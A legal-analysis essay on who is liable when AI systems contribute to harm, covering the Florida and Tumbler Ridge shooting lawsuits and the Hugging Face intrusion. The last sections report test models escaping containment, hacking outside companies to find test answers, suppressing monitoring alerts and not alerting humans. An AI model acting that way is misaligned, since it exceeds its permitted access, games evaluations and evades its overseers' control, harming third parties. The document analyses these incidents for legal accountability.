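In one version, the instructor has no idea what the man is planning. The questions come up among many ordinary ones, and the instructor answers them as he would for a hunter or a visitor. He may feel terrible afterwards, but he is no more an accomplice than a lecturer who taught bookkeeping to a future fraudster.

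In another version, the instructor becomes suspicious when he reads the questions together, but he decides that it is none of his business and keeps answering. Most people would blame him severely. He is still not clearly a principal to murder, because suspecting that someone may kill is different from intending it. That distinction is less firm if he is almost certain that the person will kill. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court cleared a man who knew that prostitutes were using his telephone answering service, but suggested that knowingly supplying goods or services for a serious crime might be enough to show intent.

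Even if the suspicious instructor escapes prosecution, the victims could sue him for negligence. In 1997, Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot and paralysed his former girlfriend. She did not have to prove that the sales clerk wanted her to be harmed.

Finally, suppose the instructor knows the plan, wants it to succeed and chooses his answers to that end. He is a principal to murder under Florida law. Uthmeier's claim is clearly true only of this instructor, yet the instructor might send the same answers in all three versions. We cannot tell from the answers alone whether he is a murderer, because that depends on what he knew and wanted.

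The public evidence from Florida does not point to a willing adviser. Uthmeier said at a press conference that the chatbot had advised on a shooting, which would suggest that the gunman had told it about one, but he was paraphrasing. His office's announcement quotes no message in which the gunman stated his plan. In a motion to dismiss one of the civil suits, OpenAI said that it could not have known what he intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If that is right, the chatbot was like the unsuspecting instructor, but the suspicious instructor is the better comparison if the questions would have alarmed a careful reader who saw them in order. The woman who brought that suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack.

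It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to know or want something, but investigators could test for knowledge in a limited sense. They could put the gunman's questions to the same version of ChatGPT twice, once as he wrote them and once with the plan stated openly. If the model answered the first set and refused the second, it had probably missed the hints. If its written reasoning mentioned a possible attack and it answered anyway, it would look more like the suspicious instructor. Most of the models that Rivasseau tested with the order to delete evidence did something similar.

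"Wanting" is harder to test. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give helpful answers, and the chatbot would presumably have answered a hunter the same way. An accomplice's intent is directed at a particular crime, and answering anyone who asks is little evidence of such intent.

The comparison with a person is more useful in a negligence case, where the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. A jury can read the chats and ask whether a careful adviser would have stopped answering, without deciding whether software has a mind. It would then have to ask whether a reasonable developer, serving a vast number of people at once, would have built a system that stopped at the same point.

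### What a company can intend

Uthmeier accepts that ChatGPT is not a person, and his target is OpenAI. "There's nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct," he said, as quoted in FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He is right. In 1909, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railway, whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts have traditionally set a stricter test, which required criminal intent among the people who direct the company.

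Both approaches start with a person who had a guilty mind. At Backpage, prosecutors could point to the staff who rewrote the prostitution advertisements. But if no OpenAI employee read the Florida chats before the shooting, nobody at the company knew that the man was dangerous, let alone wanted him to kill. Prosecutors also cannot rely on the chatbot's state of mind, because courts do not recognise a chatbot as an employee or as capable of criminal intent.

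Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to do this when deciding whether a bank knew that it had to report a customer's cash withdrawals. Knowledge can be combined because one clerk may know one fact and a colleague another. Intent can't be combined in the same way, because engineers who each know of some risk do not together intend a massacre. At most, their combined knowledge would show that OpenAI knew some violent people used its product, and that kind of general awareness was not enough in *Taamneh*.

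Uthmeier may be looking for something less than intent. He said that investigators would examine "who knew what, designed what or should have known what", and that people should be held accountable if they foresaw such tragedies and kept making money. "Should have known" is a test for negligence. He subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, from March 2024 to April 2026, and lists of its managers and the staff working on ChatGPT. These documents might show that the company ignored warnings, but they are unlikely to show that anyone wanted the gunman to succeed.

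A lesser homicide charge would fit such evidence better. The Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its badly maintained lines started a wildfire. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers who burned in a Pinto. Neither prosecutor had to show that the company wanted anyone to die. But neither case involved a deliberate killing by someone else, so a prosecutor in Florida would also have to explain why the gunman's own decision to kill did not break the chain of causation.

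The investigation was still under way in September 2026. Uthmeier was campaigning for election when he announced it, and he has not yet had to prove his comparison in court.

He has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a legal theory that does not require an accomplice. The suit, filed on 1 June 2026, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and of failing to warn users about its dangers. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes it as the first suit by a US state against the company. A federal judge has since sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

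In late September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The injunction would restrain the company before any court had found it at fault, and would affect models that had nothing to do with the shooting.

### The banned account in British Columbia

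In the Canadian case, people at OpenAI did know something about the user before the attack. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured 27 other people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

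Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over gun violence. Staff debated telling the police but decided against it, and the company banned the account. She then opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. In April 2026, a local newspaper printed a letter from Altman apologising for not telling the police about the banned account. His apology does not amount to admitting that the law required OpenAI to tell them.

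Seven families sued OpenAI in California that month. They alleged that ChatGPT's design was inherently dangerous and that the company had chosen not to warn the police, according to Field's (2026) *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*. They also accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people, including students and teachers who had been at the school, sued in September, bringing the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province of British Columbia sued later that month.

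The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The province similarly alleges that the company's leaders rejected such a recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The September plaintiffs say that the public relations team overruled the investigators. They name its head, Chris Lehane, and accuse the company of being willing to accept deaths to protect its brand, Claims Journal (2026) reports.

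Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He told Bond that the investigators report to him and that public relations play no part in their decisions. No court has yet decided who is right.

If the investigators did recommend a report to the police, the plaintiffs can prove a kind of knowledge that OpenAI may not have had in the Florida case. They would still have trouble proving aiding and abetting, because *Taamneh* requires culpable participation in the crime, and an employee who decides not to call the police may be badly wrong without wanting a massacre. Negligence is the more promising claim, but only if OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care.

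OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to British Columbia, arguing in September that any legal action belonged there, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). American judges can decline a case if another country's courts are clearly better placed to hear it. The choice of court could affect how much the victims receive, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The province itself preferred to sue in California, which does not help OpenAI's argument.

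On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked for the cases to be dismissed, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. The judge had not ruled by the following day, when the plaintiffs' detailed allegations became public.

### When a therapist has to warn

OpenAI argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty comes from a Californian case. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months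 later Poddar killed her.

Her parents sued, and California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that they had a case. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. This may mean, for example, warning the victim or telling the police. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

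OpenAI has a fairly strong argument that this duty does not extend to it. A therapist holds a licence and gets to know each patient, while most of ChatGPT's users never come to the attention of anyone at the company. It is also unclear whom OpenAI could have warned. The plaintiffs say the shooter described massacres at several kinds of places, but the published reports do not mention a threat against a named person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court that decided *Tarasoff* held that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy had not threatened a particular child.

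The plaintiffs can reply that they wanted OpenAI to give the police one name, which is more practical than warning a whole town. But the parents in *Thompson* had also complained that the county did not warn the police, and they lost. A better reply is that OpenAI had taken on part of a therapist's role by employing people to identify dangerous users. American courts sometimes hold that someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with care. By April 2026, OpenAI was telling the public that it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats. That statement came too late to prove what the company had undertaken to do in 2025, but it suggests that reporting is feasible.

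The main practical objection to a duty to warn is that it would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 users, of whom ten will attack someone, and its reviewers correctly judge 95% of the attackers and 95% of the rest. They will report nine or ten of the attackers, along with about 500 people who would not have attacked anyone. Some of those 500 may have been writing fiction or asking for help with frightening thoughts, and other people with such thoughts may stop asking for help. Therapists raised much the same worry about confidentiality in *Tarasoff*.

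This is a good reason not to make companies report everyone their software flags. It is a weaker reason for having no duty at all, since companies could instead be required to take reasonable care in deciding which cases to report. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say trained reviewers had already identified this user as a real threat.

A report to the police might not have prevented the attack. Local officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI could argue that officers who had been inside the house knew more than its reviewers did. The plaintiffs argue that evidence of a planned shooting would have made the officers see the need to act. Both arguments are plausible. In Tarasoff, the psychologist did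 tell the police, and they let Poddar go, but they had not previously had to take guns away from him.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving such decisions to the companies. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from the product. A law defining when to report would help, and would also protect a company that followed the rules and still missed an attacker.

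### More than 1,800 refusals

The argument about therapists concerns OpenAI's failure to act. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT actively helped, and they may not need to show a special relationship for that claim. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers, but California's Supreme Court answered that the station itself had created the danger. OpenAI can point out that the teenagers were careless, whereas the shooter in Tumbler Ridge killed deliberately.

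The plaintiffs say that between June 2025 and February 2026 she asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns, and that it treated them as routine. They also allege that it wrote violent scenes for her, congratulated her on getting round the ban and encouraged her wish for notoriety. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that, according to their amended complaint, she had acted out such a shooting dozens of times in her chats.

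OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help. It also rejects the claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. It says she complained about the new versions after a series of "safe completions", replies meant to help only as far as is safe. She said she would switch to another company's AI, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

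These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked. But Bot Mutiny does not report how many requests she made in total, and 1,800 refusals out of 2,000 requests would be a much higher rate than 1,800 out of 50,000. A few dangerous answers could also matter more than any number of refusals.

The refusals may help the plaintiffs. People would expect a shop assistant who turned away the same customer 1,800 times to tell the manager. OpenAI says it did not know about her second account, but the plaintiffs say she opened it on the same device as the first. If many of the refusals came from the second account, the company had a clear warning and no effective way of passing it on to a person. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting users who return after a ban, although American courts generally do not let a jury treat a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence.

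Compared with the three versions of the instructor, the alleged chats look worse than anything Uthmeier has described. A person who had written some of these messages would at least have been suspicious, and a jury might decide that he wanted the attack to happen. But it is hard to imagine the same person refusing 1,800 times and repeatedly telling her to get help. ChatGPT may not have had any settled attitude towards her that would explain both. Each reply depends on its training and on the conversation so far, so a persistent user can sometimes get an answer that the system refused earlier. This makes it hard to find a single intent behind the replies, but it does not weaken the negligence claim, because the plaintiffs are complaining partly about safeguards that fail when somebody keeps trying.

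The shooter's age and state of mind also matter. According to The News International, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called it a central issue that ChatGPT had interacted with someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties and allegedly asked for violent content. Courts usually expect more care towards young and vulnerable people. It is also harder to argue that such a user's later acts were entirely free and informed, though the shooter was 18 by the time of the attack.

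On 3 December, Corley refused to keep the quoted chats secret. She allowed the parties to black out only instructions for making weapons and references to other people. The complete logs were still sealed, and she told the two sides to discuss how much of them to publish. The complete logs should show how typical the quoted messages and the refusals were.

### Is a chatbot's answer free speech?

OpenAI's December motion also relies on the First Amendment, specifically its users' "right to receive information and ideas", NPR reports. This argument is clever because OpenAI does not have to claim that a chatbot has a right to speak. The right to receive information is well established. In 1965, the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. If developers had to pay damages whenever someone misused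 an answer, they would probably refuse many harmless questions, and ordinary users would lose information. Judge Sneed had a similar concern about books when he ruled on the mushroom guide.

The same dispute has arisen in Florida. A widow whose husband died in the university shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. OpenAI also denied that it had a duty to warn in its motion to dismiss a Florida suit.

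Both sides can find support in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, the case about the murder manual. OpenAI can say that it never intended to help anyone kill, and that the judges thought foreseeing misuse might not be enough to make someone liable for what they publish to a wide audience. The families can answer that ChatGPT was not addressing a wide audience, because it composed each answer for one person, using what that person had already written.

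Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Her ruling does not bind the judges in these cases.

The free-speech argument is most convincing for plain factual answers, which is how OpenAI describes the Florida chats, and much less so for the personal encouragement alleged in Tumbler Ridge. It also has little to do with whether OpenAI should have called the police, since a report does not stop anyone from reading an answer. At most, users might ask fewer questions if they thought the company could report them.

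### Florida's "practical control" proposal

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots aid or abet crimes, without requiring prosecutors to find a guilty employee. According to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), it would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida.

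The proposal has a sensible basis, because the company that trains and runs a chatbot is best placed to make it safer, whether or not anyone there reads a particular chat. The penalties would also affect a company in ways they could not affect software. A fine can deter the company, and a payment can compensate the victims. A monitor could check that the company has changed its practices, and a suspension would work much like losing a licence.

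But a person aids or abets a crime only if they intend to help, and the proposal keeps that requirement if it uses the words in their ordinary sense. Prosecutors would then have to show what the chatbot intended, and intent is where the comparison with a human adviser makes least sense. Legislators could drop the requirement and punish a company whenever its chatbot's answers helped a criminal. That would be very harsh on a company whose chatbot gave answers like those of the unsuspecting instructor. It might also be unconstitutional. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The justices feared that shops would sell only the books they had inspected.

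A workable version would base fault on the company's own conduct. For example, it could punish a company that failed to take reasonable precautions despite knowing that its chatbot regularly helped people who had announced violent plans. Prosecutors could prove that with internal test results and emails, without having to attribute intent to the software.

"Practical control" also needs a definition. A business that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model may control the chatbot's safety settings but not the model's training. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download controls the training but not what people later do with the model. If a company must have every kind of control to be liable, both might escape prosecution. If one kind is enough, a small business could be prosecuted for a flaw it could not fix.

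Even if Florida's legislature passes the proposal, it will not apply to the university shooting, because the US Constitution forbids new criminal penalties for past conduct. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that Uthmeier called for penalties when chatbots "engage in criminal activity". That wording could extend beyond bad advice to a crime that no user had asked for.

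## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm that no user asked for

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given the models a test of hacking skill in an environment it believed was closed. The models got out and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

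California later alleged in a lawsuit that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

"Misuse" fits this case awkwardly because OpenAI wanted a test result, whereas the man with the false accounts and the hackers who deceived Claude had a crime in mind before they wrote any instructions. OpenAI was also the developer, the deployer and the user, so it has no customer to blame, and unless the models themselves can be responsible, either OpenAI is responsible or nobody is.

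### A hacking law that requires intent

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) explain in *AI Gone Rogue* that the Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Other parts cover hacking with intent to defraud and sending code that deliberately causes damage. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to show that someone violated it, which requires proving intent.

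No OpenAI employee is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company knew about the attack while it was happening.

The models come closer in one respect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, cites a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says the report shows that some agents knew from their own reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Florida's attorney general has published nothing comparable about ChatGPT's answers to the gunman.

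But a court cannot try a model. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who doubts that judges are ready to find criminal intent in anything that is not human. The agents wrote about hacking but cannot be defendants, and the people who could be prosecuted apparently did not know any hacking was taking place.

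Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round this. One provision of the Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run such capable models on hacking tasks with their safeguards reduced. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access, and that intent is missing here.

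Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, does not expect a criminal case against OpenAI to succeed. He told AFP, in a report published by eNCA, that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to what lawyers call knowledge. Recklessness usually requires only that someone is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. On the public evidence, OpenAI may have been aware of a risk, but it is much harder to argue that it was almost certain a break-in would occur.

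President Trump had ordered federal prosecutors in June to prioritize cases against people who use AI to hack. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they still have to prove the same elements of each crime.

British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. The Act also makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the offender knows the act is unauthorised. The firm asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage to other people's computers.

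### The Morris worm

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, has compared the intrusion with the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security and had tried to make the program spread slowly enough to go unnoticed. He misjudged the rate, and computers at universities and military sites across the United States slowed down or crashed.

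Morris argued that he never meant to do any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because the law at the time required him to intend the access but not the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the case as a useful guide because the program did its harm without further direction from its creator.

Under the Morris case, someone who releases a program on purpose cannot escape guilt just because he lost control of it. But Morris wrote his program to enter strangers' computers and was surprised by how far it spread. OpenAI built models that were able to enter strangers' computers, but it ran them on its own systems and tried to keep them there.

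Cohen and colleagues also mention *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage. A judge allowed the owner's claim to proceed. This case differs in the same way, because Porsche meant to send the update to the cars.

### Agents that a user did send

On 5 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under the same hacking law against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon had complained that Perplexity's AI agents were covertly entering its customers' private accounts. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that, unlike in the Hugging Face case, Perplexity's agents were acting for human users.

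Amazon's customers had accounts and wanted the agents to use them, but nobody with any right to enter Hugging Face's private systems had invited OpenAI's models in. The judges also did not need to ask what an agent intended, because a person had wanted each visit. The ruling is therefore little help to OpenAI, and it was only a prediction about how Amazon's claim would turn out.

### If an employee had done it

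Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. eNCA quotes him as adding that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs connected with the job, so OpenAI would probably not be liable if one of its engineers hacked a former girlfriend's email. But if the company had asked one of its security specialists to take a hacking test, and he had broken into another firm to steal the answers, many courts would hold the company liable. He would have been doing his assigned work, though in a way his employer had not allowed.

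The difference would be just as large in a criminal case. The specialist would have intended to gain access, and under the federal rule used to convict the New York Central railway, prosecutors could attribute his crime to OpenAI if he committed it partly for the company's benefit. If a model takes his place, there is no guilty mind, which both his guilt and the company's would require. It seems wrong for a company to be safer from prosecution because it gave the work to software. Some lawyers would fix this by treating a model's acts as the company's own.

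A human team would also have been less likely to do it. LASST counts about 700 agents and says, again citing METR, that they did not try to notify any humans. If 700 employees had worked on a plan that some of them thought unethical, at least one would probably have told a manager or a journalist. But the agents ran on a few closely related models, so if training has left one of them unwilling to raise the alarm, the others are likely to be unwilling too.

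The employee comparison explains well why OpenAI should pay for the damage, but it is less useful for assigning blame, because an employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong. Whether OpenAI was at fault depends on what its own people knew and did.

### A dangerous animal

The law has long dealt with things, such as animals, that do harm on their own initiative and cannot stand trial. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. He calls Air Canada's chatbot a Pomeranian because it did little harm and everyone knew whom to sue. A military AI system is a pit bull because it is dangerous but has an owner. An agent with no owner is a fox if it can do only a little harm and a wolf if it can do a lot.

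Under this scheme, the models that attacked Hugging Face were pit bulls, because OpenAI still owned them even while they were out of its control for a time. Weinstock worries more about agents set to work by other agents, through so many layers that nobody can trace them back to a person. Hugging Face had this problem only briefly, because OpenAI identified the models as its own within days.

Traditionally, English and American law made the keeper of a dog pay for a bite if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal had to pay regardless. Knowing of the danger can also make a keeper criminally liable.

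*People v. Knoller* (2007) is an extreme example. Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two huge dogs in their San Francisco apartment. In January 2001, while Knoller was with them, the dogs attacked and killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway. A vet had warned the couple in writing about the dogs' size and lack of training. Witnesses described about 30 earlier occasions when the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. A jury convicted both owners of involuntary manslaughter and also convicted Knoller of second-degree murder.

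The trial judge threw out the murder verdict, and the case reached California's Supreme Court. The court held that Knoller was guilty of murder only if she knew she was endangering someone's life. Knowing that the dogs might seriously injure somebody was not enough, but she did not have to want anyone to die, or even think a death very likely. A judge reinstated the murder conviction in 2008.

The judges asked only what Knoller knew when she took the dogs into the hallway, not what the dogs intended, and the earlier incidents were the best evidence of what she knew. This approach is attractive for AI because emails and test results can show what people knew, whereas nobody is sure what it means for a model to intend something. But it does not transfer directly to hacking. A person can commit murder by knowingly endangering life, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no equivalent offence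 for someone who knowingly lets a dangerous program loose. The offence that Mishcon de Reya raises would fill that gap.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

LASST's complaint describes warnings similar to those in Knoller's case. It alleges that OpenAI's agents had first got out of the test environment by late May, that the company took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July, and that it resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok.

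California is more cautious, alleging in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. A company that ignored signs knew about the danger, as Knoller did, and may have been reckless, whereas one that missed them may only have been negligent.

The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure may not prove the same thing as Knoller's 30 incidents, because OpenAI and others discovered a number of similar attacks only after July, and an incident that nobody had noticed could not have served as a warning. The figure's significance depends on how many of these incidents OpenAI knew about when it restarted the tests.

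The state also points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That is weaker evidence than an earlier escape by the same models, because it shows only that OpenAI knew AI systems in general might be used to hack. Similarly, a dog's earlier bite gives its owner more warning than the general knowledge that large dogs sometimes bite.

Unlike Knoller, who took dogs she could not control into a shared hallway, OpenAI tried to confine its models to a closed environment, which counts in its favour. However, the closed environment is also evidence that the company foresaw the danger, since it would have had little reason to confine models it believed were harmless. The dispute is about whether the confinement was good enough and whether someone should have been watching.

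### Why the next company will find it harder to plead surprise

In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that the harm was not foreseeable because nothing like it had happened before. Calo thinks OpenAI can use this argument but later defendants cannot. He told AFP that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own security tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm running the evaluation.

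The order of events matters for blame. According to Independent Tribune, the Anthropic incidents dated from April onwards, so at least the earliest happened before anyone could have learned from Hugging Face. But now that three leading developers have reported the same kind of accident, none of them can credibly call the next one unimaginable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that the same reasoning will require ordinary businesses that use advanced agents to take reasonable precautions of their own.

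Whether a company could have foreseen a harm depends on how precisely one describes it. OpenAI could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it could have predicted that a model under test might cheat, because testers had caught many models doing so, and that a model with strong hacking skills might use them to cheat. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which fits the broader description better.

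Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may go further and treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as a sign that the safeguards were inadequate. That would be unfair to a careful company, since even good precautions sometimes fail and most accidents look more predictable afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to protect themselves by recording why they reduced any safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. Such a record could show that the company thought seriously about the risk, but also that it knew about the risk and went ahead anyway. The advice is still good, because a company without records will struggle to explain itself, and people who have to sign their names may think harder first.

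### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that the company did not plan to sue. He asked policymakers to update the law instead. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his organisation went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting.

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It relies on a Californian computer-crime law that applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. The quoted phrase covers a person who works through something else, so this law suits the case better than the federal Act does. But it still requires that the person acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following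 Hugging Face hack*.

Under the US Supreme Court's usual definition, wilful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Poor monitoring alone would not meet that definition, but restarting the tests after an escape might, if someone at OpenAI suspected that agents were still getting out and chose not to look. LASST also cites AB 316, which stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge.

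Another problem for LASST is that OpenAI's models did not attack it. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count as such a loss if an organisation spends it countering a threat to its existing mission, and not preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably reply that briefing people about AI safety is part of LASST's normal work.

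LASST wants court orders rather than damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI says it did not know about this accident, so it could obey that order and still have another. An order about how the company tests its models would be more useful, and Whitmer says he hopes the case will push the industry to change its development processes. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

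### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His suit largely avoids the question of who intended the hacking. He first claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. He argues that the testing endangers computer systems the public depends on. He also claims, under the Unfair Competition Law, that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

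Both claims concern what people at OpenAI did and said. Whether the company described its safeguards truthfully doesn't depend on a model's state of mind. The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017, a California appeals court held three paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta can argue that OpenAI likewise knew about a danger and exposed the public to it. But the lead paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over, so he has to show that OpenAI's testing remains a threat. To do so, he cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

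The state wants a judge to make OpenAI end the nuisance, change its practices and give up profits from them. It also seeks fines of $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the fines for 80 of them would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the count could be far higher for the misleading statements. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made false claims, and OpenAI has a vast number of users.

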